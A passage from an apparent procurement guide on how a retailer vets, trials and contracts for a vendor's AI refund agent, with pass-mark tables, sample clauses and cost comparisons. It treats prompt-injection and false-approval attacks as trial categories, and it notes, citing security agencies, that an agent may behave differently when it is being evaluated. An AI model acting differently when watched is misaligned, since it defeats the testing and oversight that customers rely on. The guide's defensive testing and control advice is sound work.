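The specialist will show its full test results under a confidentiality agreement. Before signing, the retailer checks that the agreement allows it to show the documents to its lawyer, its insurer and an outside tester, and to tell a regulator or a customer about a harm. The agreement must also let the parties attach the documents to the contract, since the retailer would struggle to enforce a promise about a document that the contract is not allowed to mention.

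The refunds manager and someone from IT read the documents separately, then compare notes. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) tells customers to check whether a vendor's tests match their own use, because a model tested for consumer chat may be unsuitable for healthcare decisions. The mismatch in this purchase is smaller. The specialist tested its agent on clothes shops, where returned goods are seldom dangerous, but the retailer sells kettles, and a customer who writes that one "gave off sparks" needs to reach a person.

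The readers turn each doubt into a question for the vendor, a trial case or a contract term. They find no row about gifts, so they add gift returns to the trial. They see a daily cap on total refunds but can't tell what enforces it, so they will try to exceed it. The same guide recommends testing guardrails. The readers also ask how much notice customers get of a new model, whether they can try it first and what happens to the old one. The specialist gives two weeks' notice and has never kept an old version running, so the retailer wants a contract term on that.

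The National Law Review article also warns that AI companies often change hands, change direction or fail. The specialist has 20 staff. The retailer does not mark down the specialist's test results for this, but it will need contract terms that still work if a rival buys the specialist.

### Step 4: the trial

National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends a trial before live use, with acceptance criteria, go/no-go decisions and a right for the customer to attack the system. It suggests that a vendor's refusal to hold a trial may be a warning sign.

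The retailer and the specialist sign a two-page trial agreement. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) advises keeping the terms for a pilot separate from the terms for live use. The trial agreement bars the vendor from training on the retailer's data and does not commit the retailer to anything afterwards. The retailer pays $3,000 because the Open Contracting Partnership prefers paid pilots. The Partnership also suggests asking any vendor that offers a free pilot what it usually charges.

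The retailer also has to choose the data. The National Law Review's due diligence guide suggests artificial data where real data would be sensitive. Artificial refund requests would miss the oddities that matter most, such as gifts filed in the database under the giver's name, because nobody would think to include them. The retailer therefore uses last year's requests and replaces names, addresses and card numbers consistently, so that a gift's buyer and recipient remain two different people.

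It fixes the pass marks in writing before the agent sees a case.

| Part of the trial | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, drawn at random from the whole of last year | 200 | At most 4 wrong decisions, counting refunds wrongly refused |
| Gifts, split orders, faulty goods and extended returns | 60, each worded three ways | At most 2 cases with any wrong answer |
| Requests that should reach a person | 50 | All stop before payment |
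| Hidden instructions and false claims of approval | 60 | No money to a new card and none without approval |
| Simulated payment time-outs | 60 | No double payment |
| Log check | 300 known actions | No missing entry |

*Illustrative pass marks for the refund agent.*

The second row comes partly from the law. For a business that sells in the UK, the CMA names the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which covers faulty goods, the 2013 regulations, which cover a change of mind, and any promises in the shop's own terms. It tells businesses to check that the agent applies the right time limit and amount to each kind of request. One set of trial cases can cover all three.

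Because an agent may fail at a task it has previously completed, Mayer Brown recommends a statistical pass mark on an agreed set of cases. The pass mark of at most four errors in 200 cases is a compromise between rejecting good agents and accepting bad ones. An agent that gets 1% of requests wrong will pass about 95% of the time, and one that gets 5% wrong will pass about 3% of the time. The trial is less decisive for error rates in between. An agent with a 2% error rate passes 63% of the time, and one with a 3% error rate passes 28% of the time.

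Retests can undo this. If a vendor could keep retesting until it passed, an unrepaired agent with a 3% error rate would have a 63% chance of passing within three attempts. So the retailer allows only one retest, on 200 new cases, after the vendor has explained in writing what it changed, and lowers the maximum number of errors to two. This limits the unrepaired agent's overall chance of passing to about 32%. But a properly repaired agent with a 1% error rate would fail the retest about a third of the time.

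When the agent disagrees with last year's decision, a second clerk decides the case without knowing which answer came from the agent, so that the agent is not marked wrong for correcting a clerk's mistake. The retailer tells the vendor in advance when the attack cases will run. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract management for AI technology* mentions customers whose unannounced security tests set off a vendor's alarms and interrupted the service.

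A trial on old cases has limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that many tests of agents' security are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, and that an agent may behave differently when it is being evaluated. The three wordings in the table help with the first problem. For the others, the retailer runs the last two weeks in shadow mode, in which the agent receives every live request, about 930 in total, and records what it would do while clerks decide the cases as usual. *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, recommends shadow mode until the customer has validated an agent's performance.

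The specialist's agent makes three errors in the 200 ordinary requests and passes. It also passes the attack tests, the time-out tests and the log check. It fails the awkward cases because it refunds the giver in seven of 20 gift returns. The best repair is for the retailer to add the question "Was this a gift?" to its returns form and for the vendor's software to send every "yes" to a clerk. With that change, the agent passes when tested on new cases.

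Three errors in 200 is a rate of 1.5%, but the trial can only show that the true rate is probably below 3.8%. When the retailer uses 3.8% in the earlier break-even calculation, the amount above which a refund is worth having a person review falls from $250 to about $130. The agent will start with a limit of $100.

### Step 5: turning the documents into contract terms

Vendors' standard contracts commonly state that they replace everything the parties said before signing. A failure mode list emailed in week three could then have little legal force. The retailer therefore attaches the five documents to the contract as annexes, with dates and version numbers, and adds the trial's pass marks as a sixth annex. The contract itself can stay brief, which fits the Open Contracting Partnership's advice that a good contract is "short and clear".

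The sample clauses below show how the requirements work together. They are not legal advice, and a lawyer would have to adapt them to the law that governs the contract.

> **1. Documents.** Annexes 1 to 5 form part of this Agreement and prevail over the Vendor's online terms. The Vendor warrants that the Annexes accurately describe the Agent at signature and at each update, and that they report all tests it has run of the failures in Annex 1, including those the Agent failed. **2. Start of payment.** The Customer's duty to pay begins when the Vendor has delivered every Annex in final form and the installed Agent has met the pass marks in Annex 6. If either condition is unmet 60 days after signature, the Customer may end this Agreement without payment. **3. Changes.** The Vendor shall give 30 days' notice before changing the Agent's model, instructions, tools or limits. If its own supplier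 gives it less notice, the Vendor shall notify the Customer within one business day of hearing of the change. The Customer may test the change first. Until the change passes, the Vendor shall keep the previous version running or, if it cannot, restrict the Agent to proposing refunds. **4. Records, suspension and exit.** The Customer may export the Agent's complete logs at any time, audit the Agent once a year and after any incident, and suspend the Agent without the Vendor's consent. The Customer may end this Agreement on 60 days' notice. The Vendor shall keep all logs for 13 months and make them available for 90 days after the Agreement ends.

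Under Clause 1, the vendor warrants that its documents are accurate and complete, not that the agent will make no mistakes. The National Law Review's article on boilerplate goes further and suggests a warranty that the AI's outputs will be accurate. Few vendors can honestly give that warranty, and the specialist has just measured a failure rate above zero for this agent. Under Clause 1, the vendor complies if Annex 1 gives a failure rate of 2 in 100 and the agent gets 2 in 100 wrong, but it is in breach if it left out a test in which the agent got 12 in 100 wrong. The vendor will probably ask to limit the warranty to what it knows. The retailer can accept that limit for information from the model developer but not for the vendor's own tests.

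The annexes also need firm wording on controls. The *Contract Architecture* article would hold the vendor to the security safeguards that the customer reviewed, or "substantially similar" ones. That is reasonable for encryption, which improves over time, but too loose for a $100 limit in the payment software. A vendor might replace that limit with a written instruction to the model and call it similar.

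Clause 2 is a condition precedent, an event that must happen before a duty begins. The specialist's outside test, still outstanding after step 2, will not be ready for another five weeks, so the clause lets the retailer sign now and owe nothing until the report arrives. The installed agent must also pass again, because the trial ran on a copy and the live version connects to the real payment system. The Open Contracting Partnership likewise advises tying payment to tested functionality and going live.

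The vendor will want conditions of its own, such as prompt answers from the refunds desk and a working test database. Mayer Brown considers it fair to excuse a supplier when the customer fails to do its part, but only if the supplier reports the problem promptly, carries on with the rest of the work and shows that the customer's failure caused the missed target. The retailer adds these terms to the contract.

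For clause 3, the specialist agrees to 30 days instead of its usual two weeks, except for urgent security repairs, which it must report the same day. The clause's last sentence covers cases where the model developer withdraws a model and the vendor has no old version to keep.

Clause 4 contains what Morgan Lewis calls a kill switch, the customer's right to stop the agent at once even if the vendor objects. The 60-day period is the short end of the Open Contracting Partnership's range of 60 to 90 days. A customer needs more than logs when it leaves a vendor. Mayer Brown's list of what may be missing includes the written instructions, settings, test cases and operating procedures. The retailer keeps its own copies of the returns rules and the trial cases, which it would need to brief another vendor. It also requires that the same terms bind any company that buys the specialist.

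The retailer then considers how much it could recover from the vendor, which proposes to cap its liability at a year's fees, $36,000. A month of $40 overpayments would cost the retailer $80,000, more than twice that. The National Law Review's boilerplate article suggests a higher cap for particular kinds of harm, and the retailer could ask for three times the fees. A daily limit in the payment software would protect the retailer more. Refunds that the agent makes unaided come to about $2,400 a day, so a $3,000 limit will rarely delay an honest customer. With that limit, the agent would need at least 12 days of wrong payments to reach the vendor's proposed cap, and somebody matching payments each morning should notice the problem on the first day.

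The retailer ends up with the following requirements for each document.

| Document | Minimum content | Proof | Contract term | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode list | Trigger, effect, detection, measured rate, trials, control and remaining risk for each failure | Raw results for three rows of the retailer's choice, repeated in the trial | Annexed and warranted; updated quarterly and after each change | Longer trial; agent only proposes refunds |
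| Escalation thresholds | Trigger, recipient, response time and what enforces the stop | Attempts to exceed each limit through the payment API | Vendor pays for losses when its own limit fails | Limit set with the payment company; staff approve everything else |
| Audit trail specification | Events, fields, retention period and export format | 300 known actions matched against other systems | 13 months' retention; export at any time and after exit | Retailer logs order searches, payments and emails itself |
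| Third-party validation | Tester, version, tools, scope and failures | Full report, sent by the tester | Report before payment begins; new test after a major change | Retailer hires a tester, alone or with other customers; low limit until then |
| Incident history | Dates of start, discovery and notice; cause, fix and later tests | Calls to two customers; search of public incident databases | Warranty that the list is complete; 24-hour notice of serious incidents | Short first term; nightly search of the retailer's own records |

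After the parties sign, the agent starts in the live system by proposing refunds for clerks to review. Once it has passed this stage and the outside report has arrived, it pays refunds of up to $100, and clerks check 50 of its decisions each week. To show that the error rate is below 2%, the rate on which the $250 limit is based, they need about 525 checked decisions with no more than five wrong, which takes about 11 weeks. The contract names the refunds manager to decide whether to raise the limit, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners insist that operators or designers, not the agent, determine when it needs approval.

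### When a vendor will not share its test results

Suppose instead that only the platform company's agent can connect to the retailer's order database. The company says it has test results but that no customer may see them.

The retailer asks why the vendor won't share its test results. If the vendor is protecting its methods, it can release the failure rates alone or let an outside tester read the results. If the developer of its underlying model forbids disclosure, the vendor can still share tests of its own instructions and tools. If the vendor gives no reason, the results may be poor or may not exist, and the retailer can't tell which.

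Under the CMA's guidance, a business may itself break consumer law if it doesn't check that its supplier has taken proper steps to make an agent follow that law. The vendor's refusal to share evidence would be a weak answer to a regulator, so the retailer would need its own evidence. The agent should not pay anyone until the retailer has some.

The retailer can calculate what that restriction costs. This example uses assumed costs of $7 for a clerk to handle a request from start to finish and $4 for a clerk to review an agent's proposal. The figures below exclude the cost of mistakes by either the clerk or the agent.

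| Arrangement | Reviews a month | Monthly cost, with the $3,000 subscription | Saving against $14,000 by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only proposes refunds | 2,000 | $11,000 | $3,000 |
| Agent pays small refunds on returns that the warehouse has scanned | 1,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Agent pays everything up to $250 | 200 | $3,800 | $10,200 |

Withholding the results therefore costs the retailer up to $7,200 a month. Telling the platform company this may achieve more than asking for the document again, because its salesperson can take the figure to whoever refused. Reviewing every proposal would also give two clerks nearly 50 each a day, enough that they could start approving them out of habit.

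The middle row is the better fallback. The scanned return removes a common way to cheat. The vendor's missing results matter most for attacks, so the retailer limits what an attack could achieve. The agent can pay only the original card, up to $100, and the payment company enforces a daily cap on payments. The retailer also keeps its own log of orders searched, payments made and emails sent, so it doesn't depend on the vendor to explain a wrong refund. It signs for six months. If it still has no results by then, it looks for a connector that would let the specialist's agent read the database.

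If the platform company also refuses a trial, the retailer should buy from another vendor or keep its clerks. It would have no evidence from either side about how the agent behaves, and a contract can't provide any.

### When a vendor sells only on standard terms

The subscription service has decent documents, but its lawyers won't change the contract. The retailer compares the standard terms with its four sample clauses and sorts the differences by what it can do about them without the vendor's consent.

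The retailer can fix several of these problems itself. The service keeps logs for only 90 days, so the retailer exports them every night and stores them for 13 months. The contract gives the retailer no right to suspend the agent, but the payment company issued the agent's access token to the retailer, which can cancel the token at any time. The standard term is three years with automatic renewal, so the retailer chooses the monthly plan, which has a higher price but lets it leave sooner and reduces its need for an exit clause.

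Model changes are harder, since the service may make them without notice. Clerks can watch for them by checking 50 randomly chosen decisions a week. If an update raised the agent's error rate from 2% to 10%, stopping the agent at three or more errors would catch the change in the first full week about 89% of the time. At the old rate, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 8% of weeks, or four times a year. The agent would have decided about 470 requests by the end of that first week, so the retailer also sets an alert for any change in the version number in the log.

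The retailer still needs the warranty, the 24-hour notice of incidents and the liability cap, which only the vendor can supply. It turns to the order form, which records what it is buying. The National Law Review's boilerplate article suggests using this form to specify how human review will work. A vendor that can't reopen its master terms may still agree to state in the order form that the agent stops above $100 and that the attached documents are accurate on the date of signature. The article also points out that a vendor that refuses one term may negotiate on another. If it won't indemnify a customer for wrong outputs, it may agree to better error detection or more human review, which can be worth more to a retailer than the right to sue over a $40 refund.

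The retailer must read the standard terms for any clause that overrides the order form. If there is one, the additions may have no effect, and the retailer should treat the documents as information rather than as promises.

If the order form is signed, the retailer could run the subscription service's agent at the $100 limit on monthly terms. Otherwise, the retailer would have no promise that the documents are true and no right to be told about incidents. It could still use the agent to propose refunds, which would require 2,000 reviews a month, but the specialist offers more for the same subscription price, and the retailer has already read the specialist's documents.
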